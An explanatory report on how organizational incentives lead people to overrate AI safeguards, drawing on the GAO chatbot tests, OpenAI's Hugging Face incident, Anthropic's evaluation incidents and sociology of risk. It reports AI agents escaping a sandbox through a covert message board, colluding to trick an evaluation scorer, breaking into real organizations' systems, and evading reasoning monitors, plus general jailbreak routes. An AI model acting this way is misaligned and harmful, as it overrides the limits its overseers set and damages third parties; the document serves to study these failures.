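# How organizational incentives inflate confidence in AI safety controls

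## What is an AI safeguard, and what does it mean to overrate one?

An AI safeguard, or safety control, is any measure meant to stop an artificial intelligence system from causing harm. The term covers the training that leads a chatbot to refuse a request for bomb-making instructions, the software that screens what users type, and the employee who must approve an action before a program carries it out. Companies and governments decide where to use AI partly based on how well they think these safeguards work. If they overrate a safeguard, meaning they believe it works better than it does, they will use the system in places, or give it powers, that they would otherwise have ruled out. Many of the people who judge safeguards also have a reason to rate them highly, such as a vendor who wants to make a sale or an executive who has promised a launch date.

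Government standards scientists and others have found that nobody can fully secure an AI system, a finding repeated in *Malicious Use Of Generative AI* (2025), a briefing from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. A buyer therefore needs to know how much harm a safeguard prevents.

### The main kinds of safeguard

Developers train the model itself to refuse harmful requests. Human raters score sample answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they scored highly. Developers also write attacks on the model and train it to refuse them. A model trained this way can still answer a harmful request when the wording changes. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, put 647 harmful requests to an open model, Gemma-4-31B, in both blunt and indirect phrasing. Over eight tries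 at each version, the model answered 12 of the blunt requests and 340 of the indirect ones at least once. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review guided by experts from more than 30 countries, list other ways around a refusal, such as writing in a cipher or splitting a harmful task into steps that look harmless.

A guardrail is a filter outside the main model that screens its inputs or outputs. It is usually a smaller model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, and it can check only what reaches it. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) sent 100 harmful requests to a chatbot. One text-only guardrail blocked all of them when they were typed but none when the same words were sent as pictures.

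Monitoring means checking a system while it is in use. Software or staff check conversations, the model's written reasoning or its internal activity for signs of misuse or deception, and the company can then close an account or halt a task. Bengio and colleagues warn that some misuse is hard to spot this way, and that a model trained to produce harmless-looking reasoning can learn to mislead its monitors.

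Isolation means running an AI agent, a system that takes actions as well as producing text, in a closed computing environment (a "sandbox") where it cannot reach the internet or real files. Developers use sandboxes for testing and sometimes for ordinary work. Isolation protects only while the sandbox is secure and the task needs nothing outside it. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acknowledges that any task needing network access breaks the isolation.

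Human review means a person checks an AI system's actions before they take effect, but reviewers get tired and tend to trust the system. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of the permission requests they see. The company also had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers and insert one plainly dangerous command into each session. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, and the refusal rate fell to about 5% among those who had already clicked through 50 or more requests.

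### The parties

The developer trains the model. The vendor may be the developer selling a product that contains the model, a firm that licenses the model for its own product, or a firm that sells only a guardrail. The buyer is the company, hospital or public agency that uses the product, typically after reading sales material, a contract and perhaps a system card, which is the developer's description of a model's tests, risks and safeguards. An auditor gives an outside opinion on whether the controls exist and operate, and a regulator sets rules and can punish those who break them.

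The people who test a safeguard know the most about how well it works, and people further from the testing know less. Bengio and colleagues note that the companies involved share little information with one another, and that policymakers have limited access to what developers know about their own tests.

### What overrating means

A buyer overrates a safeguard when they believe it protects more than it does. For example, a buyer who thinks a guardrail stops 97 of every 100 harmful requests, when it stops 60, overrates it by 37 percentage points. A buyer can also overrate the range of harms a safeguard covers. They may correctly judge how well a guardrail handles typed requests but wrongly assume it also covers pictures.

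It is hard to observe how much protection a safeguard delivers, because nobody has a full list of the harmful requests it missed. In practice, one has to compare the belief in the safeguard with the evidence for it. A buyer who is certain of a 97% figure because it appears in a brochure has overrated the product, even if the figure turns out, by luck, to be correct. Ideally, beliefs are calibrated, so that stated confidence matches how often they prove right.

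Buyers can come to overrate a safeguard in three ways, which call for different remedies. One is that the claim is false, as when a vendor advertises 97% effectiveness and a competent test would find 60%. The vendor may not be lying, since a salesperson can repeat in good faith a figure from last year's version. Penalties for false statements address this problem.

Or the claim is true but narrower than the buyer takes it to be. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrail models. The most accurate of them, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of prompts from public collections correctly, and 33.8% of prompts newly written for the study. A vendor who quoted the 91% would be telling the truth about prompts that the guardrail may have met in training. There were only 145 new prompts, so the size of the drop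 is uncertain, but another guardrail lost just 6.5 points on them, which suggests that difficulty alone does not explain it. Here the buyer needs to know the test conditions. (Safetywashing, the presentation of other work as progress on safety, can involve a false claim or a narrow one.)

In other cases the evidence was available but nobody read it. Anthropic's engineering post describes "auto mode", an automated check that approves or blocks the coding agent's actions. The post reports that the check missed 17% of 52 real dangerous actions, though with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It also warns that the check cannot simply replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. A company that turns on the check for its production servers without reading the post overrates the check, but no one has misled the company, and more disclosure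 would not help.

It can be hard to classify a real statement as false or merely narrow. The programmer Simon Willison recorded a public conversation in which Cat Wu of Anthropic, weeks before the company published its tests, said "we've pretty much mitigated every attack", and added that the main risks were far lower than with an average human reviewer. In the published results, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent through planted instructions succeeded against three Claude models running auto mode. But the auto mode check missed 7% of a separate set of artificial attacks, which the testing firm Apollo Research built to find the check's weak points. Wu's remark could be either false or narrow, depending on which attacks a listener had in mind.

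### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a vendor claims that its guardrail catches 97% of harmful requests. The buyer's chatbot receives a million requests a month, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful. The guardrail also wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests.

| | If it catches 97% | If it catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that get past it each month | 30 | 400 |
| Harmless requests it blocks each month | 9,990 | 9,990 |
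| Share of all blocks that hit a harmful request | about 9% | about 6% |
| Chance that someone who tries 20 times gets through at least once | about 46% | over 99.9% |

The buyer would have trouble telling which column is true. Missed requests raise no alerts, and the dashboard would look similar in both cases, with 10,960 total blocks if 30 harmful requests get past each month and 10,590 if 400 do.

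The buyer also can't learn anything about false alarms from the 97%, because a guardrail that blocked every request would catch 100% of the harmful ones. Vendors trade false alarms against misses. In Anthropic's post on auto mode, a fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of real dangerous actions, while the full two-stage system wrongly blocked 0.4% and missed 17%. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark of 18 guardrail models, found that some block large amounts of safe content and others let through too much unsafe content.

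False alarms can decide whether a safeguard gets used at all. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, describes an earlier guardrail that refused 0.38% of real traffic and needed 23% more computing, which together limited its deployment. The invented product's false alarm rate is more than twice that. A published rate may also not apply to other kinds of requests. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) found that low false blocking on one set of harmless requests did not carry over to legitimate questions on the same topics as the harmful ones. And because harmless requests so outnumber harmful ones, about ten of every eleven blocks in the example fall on an innocent user even when the claim is true. For detectors of faked audio and video, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) proposes that evaluators report how many interventions hit a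 real attack and how common they assume attacks to be.

Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. If a safeguard misses 3% of attacks, someone who tries 20 times has about a 46% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.97²⁰), assuming the tries are independent. The chance is higher for someone who learns from each refusal, but resending identical text to a filter that always gives the same verdict doesn't help. For GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, investigators covertly tested four leading chatbots in spring 2026, and on every platform they triggered the safeguards and then got around them.

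The 97% also doesn't account for what the model would have done without the guardrail. Suppose the chatbot's own training already makes it refuse 900 of the 1,000 harmful requests. The 30 that the guardrail misses could all be among the other 100. The claim would still be true, but the guardrail would have stopped only 70 of the 100 requests that the model would have answered. Karne found a tendency of this kind. With false alarms held at 1%, all seven monitors in the study caught the indirect requests that the model refused anyway more often than the ones it answered, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. Zhang and colleagues counted how many refusals came from each component, keeping the guardrail, the models and the set of requests the same. The guardrail's share was 0% when the request arrived as a picture, 41% to 45% when it arrived as encoded text, and 99% when the testers gave the guardrail the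 unencoded request. Some vendors publish the baseline. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports a figure similar to the invented 97%, with over 95% of attempts to break the safeguards refused, and also reports that the model blocked 14% on its own.

A buyer might respond by installing two such guardrails. If each misses 3% of harmful requests and their misses are independent, 0.09% get past both, or about one a month instead of 30. If the misses have a correlation of ρ, the joint miss rate is 0.0009 + 0.0291ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5 about 15 requests a month get past both. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found that safeguards stacked around one model tend to fail together, so multiplying their separate miss rates will usually understate their combined miss rate.

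### The opposite error

Buyers can also underrate a safeguard. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) call inappropriate reliance "misuse" and the rejection of capable automation "disuse", and say both can harm safety and profit. In *The more you know*, Kraus (2019) describes a driver who distrusts an automated car and keeps hold of the wheel, although the car would have driven more safely.

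Assuming the worst about every safeguard would be unsafe. In Anthropic's study of permission requests, human testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode, an automated check, blocked 89% of the same commands. On those figures, a firm that keeps manual approval because it distrusts automation would be underrating the automated check and overrating its own staff. However, Anthropic sells auto mode, and the difference may be smaller among engineers who guard their own servers, because the testers had no project of their own at stake.

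### Incentives as a cause

A good test and a few interviews can show that people believe a safeguard protects more than it does. It is harder to prove that incentives inflate their confidence, because that causal claim requires showing that they would have believed less if they had stood to gain less.

Developers have plenty of motive to overrate their safeguards. GAO's 2025 briefing describes their incentives as focused mainly on performance rather than on problems such as malicious use, and Bengio and colleagues report the argument that those incentives fit poorly with thorough risk assessment. Neither source measures how the incentives affect anyone's beliefs, and a safeguard can be overrated without them. Zhang and colleagues traced the inflated 99% to test software that stores only one version of each prompt, so it cannot distinguish the prompt an attacker sent from the one in the benchmark.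 They found the same flaw in four other released test programs. A careful researcher with no commercial stake would get the inflated figure simply by reusing the code.

Incentives may still determine whether anyone looks for such a flaw, since a seller has little reason to check for an error that makes its product look good. Two kinds of evidence could settle what role incentives play. One is tests of the same safeguard by people with different stakes in the result, such as a guardrail's seller and an outsider. The other is internal records showing that staff knew of a lower figure than the one their company reported.

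## How far have safeguards fallen short of what their makers said?

Outsiders can compare safeguards with their makers' statements by testing public products or by reading what companies and investigators publish after a safeguard fails. In 2026 both kinds of evidence became available for the largest developers. The evidence shows many failures but fewer false statements, partly because a failure doesn't contradict a developer who says only that it keeps improving its safeguards.

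### Covert tests of public chatbots

In spring 2026, GAO investigators tested whether someone could use commercial chatbots to plan an attack. After talking to experts, they chose two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. They used usage statistics to pick the four most popular platforms (Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini) and randomly assigned two to each scenario. The investigators posed as ordinary users and did not warn the companies.

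All four platforms produced information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack, each in under 12 hours. The investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and expert interviews. GAO notes that the information wasn't new, but the platforms put it together within hours rather than weeks or months. Safeguards on every platform refused requests, removed information or suspended the account, but the investigators got past them with common methods.

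According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), GAO ran the experiment once per platform and did not disclose which product gave which result. Nobody can use the results to rank the four products, and they give only a rough idea of how often such an attempt succeeds. If every attempt had the same chance of success, and that chance were below about 47%, four successes out of four would happen less than 5% of the time. The tests are therefore good evidence that a determined user often succeeds, but four tests are too few to distinguish a success rate of 60% from one of 100%.

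GAO's result is also compatible with a high catch rate for single requests. Someone who made an independent attempt every seven minutes for 12 hours would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one past the invented guardrail, even though it catches 97% of harmful requests.

The four companies told GAO that they continually test their systems, keep expanding their safeguards and use several layers of security. They also said they had made improvements since the tests. Outsiders can't check the claimed improvements against GAO's results, because the report became public only on November 18, 2026, more than five months after the spring tests. A second round of tests would be needed to show whether the improvements worked.

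In November and December 2025, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online harms, tested ten chatbots with 18 scenarios and found differences between them. If one chatbot refuses a request that another answers, the second chatbot's maker can't blame its result on the general limits of the technology. However, a ranking based only on harmful requests favors chatbots that refuse too much.

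### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox. OpenAI had not given the agents internet access or a way to contact one another, but they could install software through an internal package service. In its August 26 account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says it "had tested and validated this sandbox".

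The agents turned the package service into a message board, then used previously unknown flaws in the service to reach the internet. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI to study the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI quotes some agents that found the message board, judged the activity unethical and declined to join.

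According to a technical report OpenAI published, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI says the attack did not affect its own customers' data.

The technical report also describes several warnings before the attack and one after it.

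| Date | What staff or monitoring tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet | Leaders who handled the July 5 incident were unaware of the message board |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged unusual scanning, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and its message board | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run |
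| July 5 | An alert led responders to find that someone had taken administrator-level control of the package service | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on July 7 |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI stopped the tests and, on July 20, linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack |

OpenAI's staff closed the routes they knew about before they resumed the tests. Their decision to resume makes sense only if they thought the repaired isolation would hold. By July 8 the agents had a new message board and were online again, and the breach of Hugging Face began on July 11.

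OpenAI's public descriptions of its test environment's isolation were accurate only in a narrow sense. In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its benchmarks run in "a highly isolated environment", but explained in the same statement that the agents had escaped from it. A week later, the company added that the environment had not given the models direct internet access. That was true, but the package service had internet access, and OpenAI reported in August that agents had first used the service to get online on May 26.

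In its August account, OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot" and says it should never have happened. It attributes the attack partly to misaligned behavior by the models and partly to the absence of safeguards that it uses in its public products. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software can reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold, on a test it built after the attack. It also says that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

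These are new safety claims, and they need the same scrutiny as the old ones. OpenAI used its findings from the investigation to improve how well its monitor spots this kind of behavior, so a test on the same attack probably overstates how well the monitor works. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and nobody stopped the run in response to the June 27 alert. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a very severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If the hundredfold reduction applied evenly to the 700 attackers, seven would remain. Even a few agents could matter, because METR traced the main message board back to a single agent, though seven might have got nowhere without the others' help.

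METR's investigation is the best outside check on OpenAI's account, but it was limited. Its team spent six days on OpenAI's premises and studied mostly the week of July 7 to 13, so it did not cover the earlier incidents in training or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. It also did not check OpenAI's claims about which safeguards would have worked. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR says that, apart from exceptions it marks, the company removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, and it had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. METR stands by its findings but acknowledges that, when drafting and editing, it took into account the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in.

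### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in state court in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to maintain them. The state makes these allegations "based on information and belief" and has yet to prove them.

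California alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in sandboxes strong enough to prevent real-world damage. The state says that OpenAI broke its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If those 27 are included in the larger count, more than 50 were undisclosed.

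The gap would matter a great deal to anyone who was using public disclosures to judge how well OpenAI contains its models. But a count of this kind is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the incidents were, how many tests OpenAI ran and what counts as losing control. An agent that briefly reaches a forbidden web page and an agent that breaks into another company might each count once. On July 28 OpenAI said that its review had found no other activity as severe or as large in scale as the Hugging Face attack, which could be true even if there were 80 lesser incidents. Nor does an undisclosed incident make an earlier statement false, unless the company had implied that its list was complete. (Whether it had a duty to report them is a separate question.)

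According to AiSeek's *California Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents, Citing at Least 80 Loss-of-Control Events* (2026), OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by saying it is strengthening its safeguards and transparency, which does not address whether its earlier assurances were misleading. OpenAI's August account conflicts with the complaint on one point, how the company learned it had lost control. California says OpenAI claims to have learned this only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. By OpenAI's account, Hugging Face announced a breach on July 16 without naming OpenAI as the source, OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day after finding its credentials among the agents' files.

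The state wants the court to order OpenAI to end the alleged practices and give up any profits from them. It also seeks a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of California's Unfair Competition Law.

### Anthropic's test incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on July 30, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, across three incidents, in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the tests, which asked the model to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet because the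 two companies had misunderstood each other about the setup.

The models reached real systems without having to break out of anything. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and gained access to several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organizations before publishing its account of the incidents, and neither had noticed.

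On September 9, Anthropic published a longer analysis that revised much of its first account.

| | Anthropic's account on July 30 | Anthropic's account on September 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of incidents | Three, the earliest in April | Four, the earliest in January |
| Why the models attacked real systems | They believed the systems were part of the exercise, so this was closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment | Their reasoning favored that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it, and their behavior was misaligned |
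| The newest model, which stopped when it realized its target was real | A reason for cautious optimism | Possibly luck, since the model kept attacking in most re-runs from points in the same transcript |
| Whether the safeguards on public products would have stopped the attacks | Yes | One set of filters would have blocked the three main incidents, and the auto mode check would have blocked two of them |

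Anthropic's first search missed some transcripts in which the model had internet access. The company found the fourth incident while gathering records for METR, about seven months after it happened. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar severity.

The September analysis also reports that, in Anthropic's tests, one of its new safeguards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the one that most concerned the company. The safeguard uses monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. The model's written reasoning led them to conclude that it was in a simulation and was harming nobody. Anthropic's new live blocking monitors did catch the behavior reliably. The first result complicates OpenAI's claim about its own monitor, which also reads written reasoning. A monitor that catches the agents in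 the Hugging Face attack, which often wrote openly about what they were doing, could still miss a model whose reasoning settles on a harmless explanation.

Anthropic's earlier system cards had warned the public about milder forms of the two problems it identified, biased reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a task, but its audits before release did not reveal how severe they were. Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that had no solution within bounds and gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real. When it later built such a test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The audits had therefore given false assurance on this point to anyone who relied on them.

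Nobody outside the company has yet published a check on this account. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. In a September 2 letter, the Office of US Rep. Casar (2026) called the company's earlier answers to his questions insufficient. The office complained that Anthropic had not released the logs he asked for or addressed how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorized containers in the past year, a figure that would be more comparable to the 80 that California attributes to OpenAI.

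### Safeguards missing in internal use

Both companies' incidents happened while they were using models that lacked some of the safeguards customers get. Developers have a good reason to remove some safeguards for testing. If a filter blocks every attempt to hack a computer, the test measures the filter, and the developer learns little about how dangerous the model would be without it. The developer needs that information to decide how strong the released product's safeguards should be.

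OpenAI turned off the filters that normally block high-risk hacking requests and tested models that were less inclined to refuse them. It also did not use the instructions, surrounding software and automatic review of actions that come with its products. Anthropic left out its filters and the monitoring it uses to prevent misuse, but kept the models' safety training.

When these safeguards are removed, safety depends much more on isolation. Anthropic said in July that testing without them is safe only if the test is properly contained. OpenAI's containment had flaws that nobody knew about, and Anthropic's was missing because of a setup error. In a public product, other safeguards might have made up for either failure.

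The need to measure a model's full ability explains only some of the missing safeguards, because a monitor that raises an alarm without blocking anything need not change how well a model performs. OpenAI was already monitoring written reasoning in many of its training runs and in most internal use of its coding agents, but not in the tests that led to the attack. Anthropic said that real-time monitoring of its test logs would have helped reveal the open internet connection sooner. Since the attack, OpenAI has required monitoring of reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools during reinforcement learning or evaluation.

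A buyer who reads a description of a product's safeguards may learn nothing about how the developer handles the same model internally. The description can still be accurate, and these incidents do not show that the safeguards on ChatGPT or Claude work worse than their makers said. But they do show that the risk from a model extends beyond its customers. Hugging Face was not attacking anyone or testing anything when the agents broke in. A system card for ChatGPT would not have helped it prepare, because the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

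### Inflated claims and imperfect safeguards

None of these cases gives a failure rate for ordinary use, so a company can't use them to estimate how often its own employees or customers will get harmful answers. GAO chose severe scenarios, and its investigators kept trying after the safeguards reacted, as a real attacker might but most users would not. Testers have good reason to choose hard cases, since a safeguard that stops only careless attackers is of little use.

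Incident counts have a different bias, because people can report only the incidents they notice. Anthropic searched for incidents because OpenAI had disclosed an attack, and its first search missed a case. A company that searches harder will tend to find more, so a high count can reflect either poor safeguards or a thorough search. California's figure of 80 for OpenAI also isn't comparable with Anthropic's four, because the first counts losses of control during testing and the second counts cases in which a model gained unauthorized access to outsiders' systems.

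The tests and incident reports also do not measure what buyers believed. To show that a hospital or a bank overrated ChatGPT's safeguards, someone would have to ask its staff what they expected or examine what they let the system do. The incident reports do contain indirect evidence that people close to a safeguard can overrate it, even when they know far more about it than any customer does. OpenAI resumed its tests two days after finding a serious compromise, and Anthropic and Irregular ran theirs without fully checking whether the machines could reach the internet. In both cases, the companies acted as though their tests were better isolated than they were.

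The GAO tests show that safeguards are imperfect, but GAO set out to describe how people could misuse commercial AI, not to check a particular company's claim. A safeguard that fails against a persistent attacker can still stop many others. The results would count against a company's claim that its product could not help anyone plan an attack. The CNN and CCDH study is stronger evidence that some products could do better, but a difference between two chatbots doesn't show that either maker exaggerated.

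The Hugging Face attack shows that OpenAI overrated its isolation. Whether it also made an inflated public claim depends largely on the assurances that California describes. OpenAI has acknowledged that its reasoning monitors did not run on the tests in question, so a promise of constant oversight of all such tests would have been false. A promise covering only its released models or certain training runs could have been true but narrower than the public took it to be. The court would need the wording and date of each assurance to determine what OpenAI promised, and internal records to establish whether staff knew at the time that the assurance was wrong.

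Anthropic's July account contains the clearest overstatement, because the company itself withdrew the claim. It wrote in September that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". The claim was about why a failure happened rather than how strong a safeguard was, but it had supported the company's optimism that tighter controls and further alignment work could overcome this type of risk. Anthropic attributes the mistake to a preliminary analysis that it completed quickly so it could disclose the incidents sooner. A company would also have a commercial reason to prefer that a setup error, rather than a misaligned model, explained the failure, but nothing Anthropic has published shows that this influenced what it wrote.

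## What does the sociology of risk say about false assurance?

OpenAI restarted its tests two days after it found a serious compromise, although its staff knew more about the sandbox than anyone outside the company. Sociologists and safety researchers have described similar decisions at NASA, in the oil industry and in Britain's Ministry of Defence. Few of the people in their accounts lied, and many worked hard on safety. They trusted a safeguard because of how their organization interpreted warnings, wrote plans and checked its own work. These cases help explain false assurance, which is confidence in safety based on an activity that did not reveal a problem, or could not have.

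### Normalization of deviance

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and its crew of seven died. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings that should have sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had known about O-ring damage for years. *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA center in charge of the boosters, recounts that Thiokol's engineers warned about the effect of cold on the rings the night before the launch. Company executives and NASA project managers refused to delay it.

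The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how engineers came to accept O-ring damage on the space shuttle, a process she called the "normalization of deviance". People accept a departure from expected performance, nothing terrible follows, and they come to expect the departure. In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why the warnings did not look alarming at the time. A flight with damage was often followed by one with less damage or none, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. Some damage came from circumstances so unusual that nobody expected them to recur. Once damage became frequent, engineers took its regularity as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted. Each review compared new damage with what the previous review had accepted, so the limit rose without a deliberate decision.

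NASA's formal controls did not stop this drift. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, NASA had rated the O-rings "Criticality 1" since December 1982, meaning that they had no backup and their failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985 a project manager placed a formal constraint on further launches, then regularly waived it. NASA also held a Flight Readiness Review before each launch. Vaughan describes these reviews as formal and adversarial, but the reviewers depended on the project's own engineers for their data. Their approval of a flight therefore made everyone more confident but provided little new information.

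Vaughan calls this problem "structural secrecy" because the organization's structure kept people from seeing how serious the damage was, even though nobody hid it. NASA's internal safety staff relied on the organization they oversaw for funding and could not run their own tests. The Presidential Commission found that nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the call between NASA and Thiokol the night before the launch.

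Vaughan and the Commission differ on how much to blame the managers. *Power to Explore* reports that the Commission concluded that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes Vaughan's finding that "no one was playing 'Russian roulette'". The threat of punishment might have deterred the managers from giving false assurances if they knew of the danger, but it would have done little if they sincerely believed the shuttle was safe.

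Later events give Vaughan some support. NASA moved or retired the managers responsible, rewrote its rules and let engineers into every level of review. In 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of foam struck the wing. Foam debris also had a long history, and NASA had come to accept it. However, Vaughan notes that the new safety office never received the direct authority the Commission had asked for, so NASA did not fully try the Commission's remedy.

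### Fantasy documents, audits and decoupling

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for disasters that nobody had ever managed. The planners had no experience to learn from, whereas the O-ring engineers had flights. Before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, the consortium that ran the oil terminal had a plan to clean up a very large spill. The ship spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. The barge that should have carried the equipment was out of service, and crews recovered only a small part of the oil.

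Clarke calls such plans "fantasy documents". Nobody had cleaned up an open-water spill of that size, so the planners reasoned from much smaller ones. The plan still helped persuade regulators and the public that experts had the risk under control. Clarke found the same pattern in plans to evacuate part of Long Island after a nuclear accident and to protect civilians in a nuclear war. He did not think the planners were simply lying; a detailed plan can also reassure the people who write it.

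In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power explains why outside audits often fail to expose a plan that can't work. He studied Britain in the 1980s and 1990s, when auditing spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and local government. Auditors cannot watch every operation or lecture, so they check whether the hospital or university has a system for checking its own quality. Managers learn to produce the records that auditors want. A hospital can then pass its audit while its patients do badly, because the auditor didn't check how the patients fared.

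The inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London, which killed 31 people, heard evidence of the same problem. Railway companies had to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) quotes a former railway inspector who told the inquiry that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground, and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

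In the 1970s, John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued, partly from the example of schools, that organizations gain legitimacy by adopting the policies outsiders expect of them. These policies can get in the way of daily work, so organizations keep the policies and the work separate, which Meyer and Rowan called "decoupling". School officials, for example, check teachers' credentials carefully but seldom inspect what happens in class.

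Meyer and Rowan mainly described a gap between policy and practice, in which an organization does not do what its policy says. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell added a gap between means and ends, in which an organization follows its policy but the policy does little to achieve the goal. They expected this second gap to become more common as outsiders demanded more proof that organizations follow their own rules.

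The distinction affects what an auditor of an AI safeguard can find. If a developer promises to monitor all its tests but leaves some unmonitored, an auditor with access to the logs can find the gap between policy and practice. But a developer might instead run every test it promised, using prompts it had already used to train its guardrail, and an auditor who confirmed only that the tests took place would find nothing wrong.

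### Probative blindness

In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, the safety engineers Rae and Alexander (2017) call work of this last kind "probatively blind", meaning that it gives people confidence in safety out of proportion to what they learn from it about real problems. The term applies to a particular test or review on a particular occasion, so a method that works well in one place can be blind in another.

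How much a passed test should raise confidence depends on how often an unsafe system would also pass. In a hypothetical example, an engineer thinks a system has a 70% chance of being safe, and safe systems pass the test 95% of the time. If unsafe systems pass 10% of the time, a pass should raise the engineer's confidence to about 96%. If unsafe systems pass 90% of the time, a pass should raise it only to about 71%, even though the test report could look the same.

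Rae and Alexander examined four accident investigations and looked for safety work that had failed to change anyone's mind. One investigation concerned the Boeing 787. In January 2013 a battery on a parked plane caught fire, and nine days later a battery on another 787 failed in flight. In 2006 GS Yuasa, the battery maker, drove a nail through a single cell to cause a short circuit, and concluded from this one documented test that a failure would not spread to neighboring cells. It did not run the test at the battery's maximum operating temperature or on the final design. The company also scanned every battery for defects, but at settings that could not show them.

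Thales, which designed the power subsystem, then used GS Yuasa's figures. Boeing used Thales's analysis, and the Federal Aviation Administration reviewed Boeing's. All of the approvals rested on the same weak test, though each looked like a further check. The safety assessment estimated that a cell would vent smoke less than once in ten billion flight hours. Both failures came within the fleet's first 52,000 hours. At the claimed rate, the chance of even one failure in that time would have been below 1 in 190,000.

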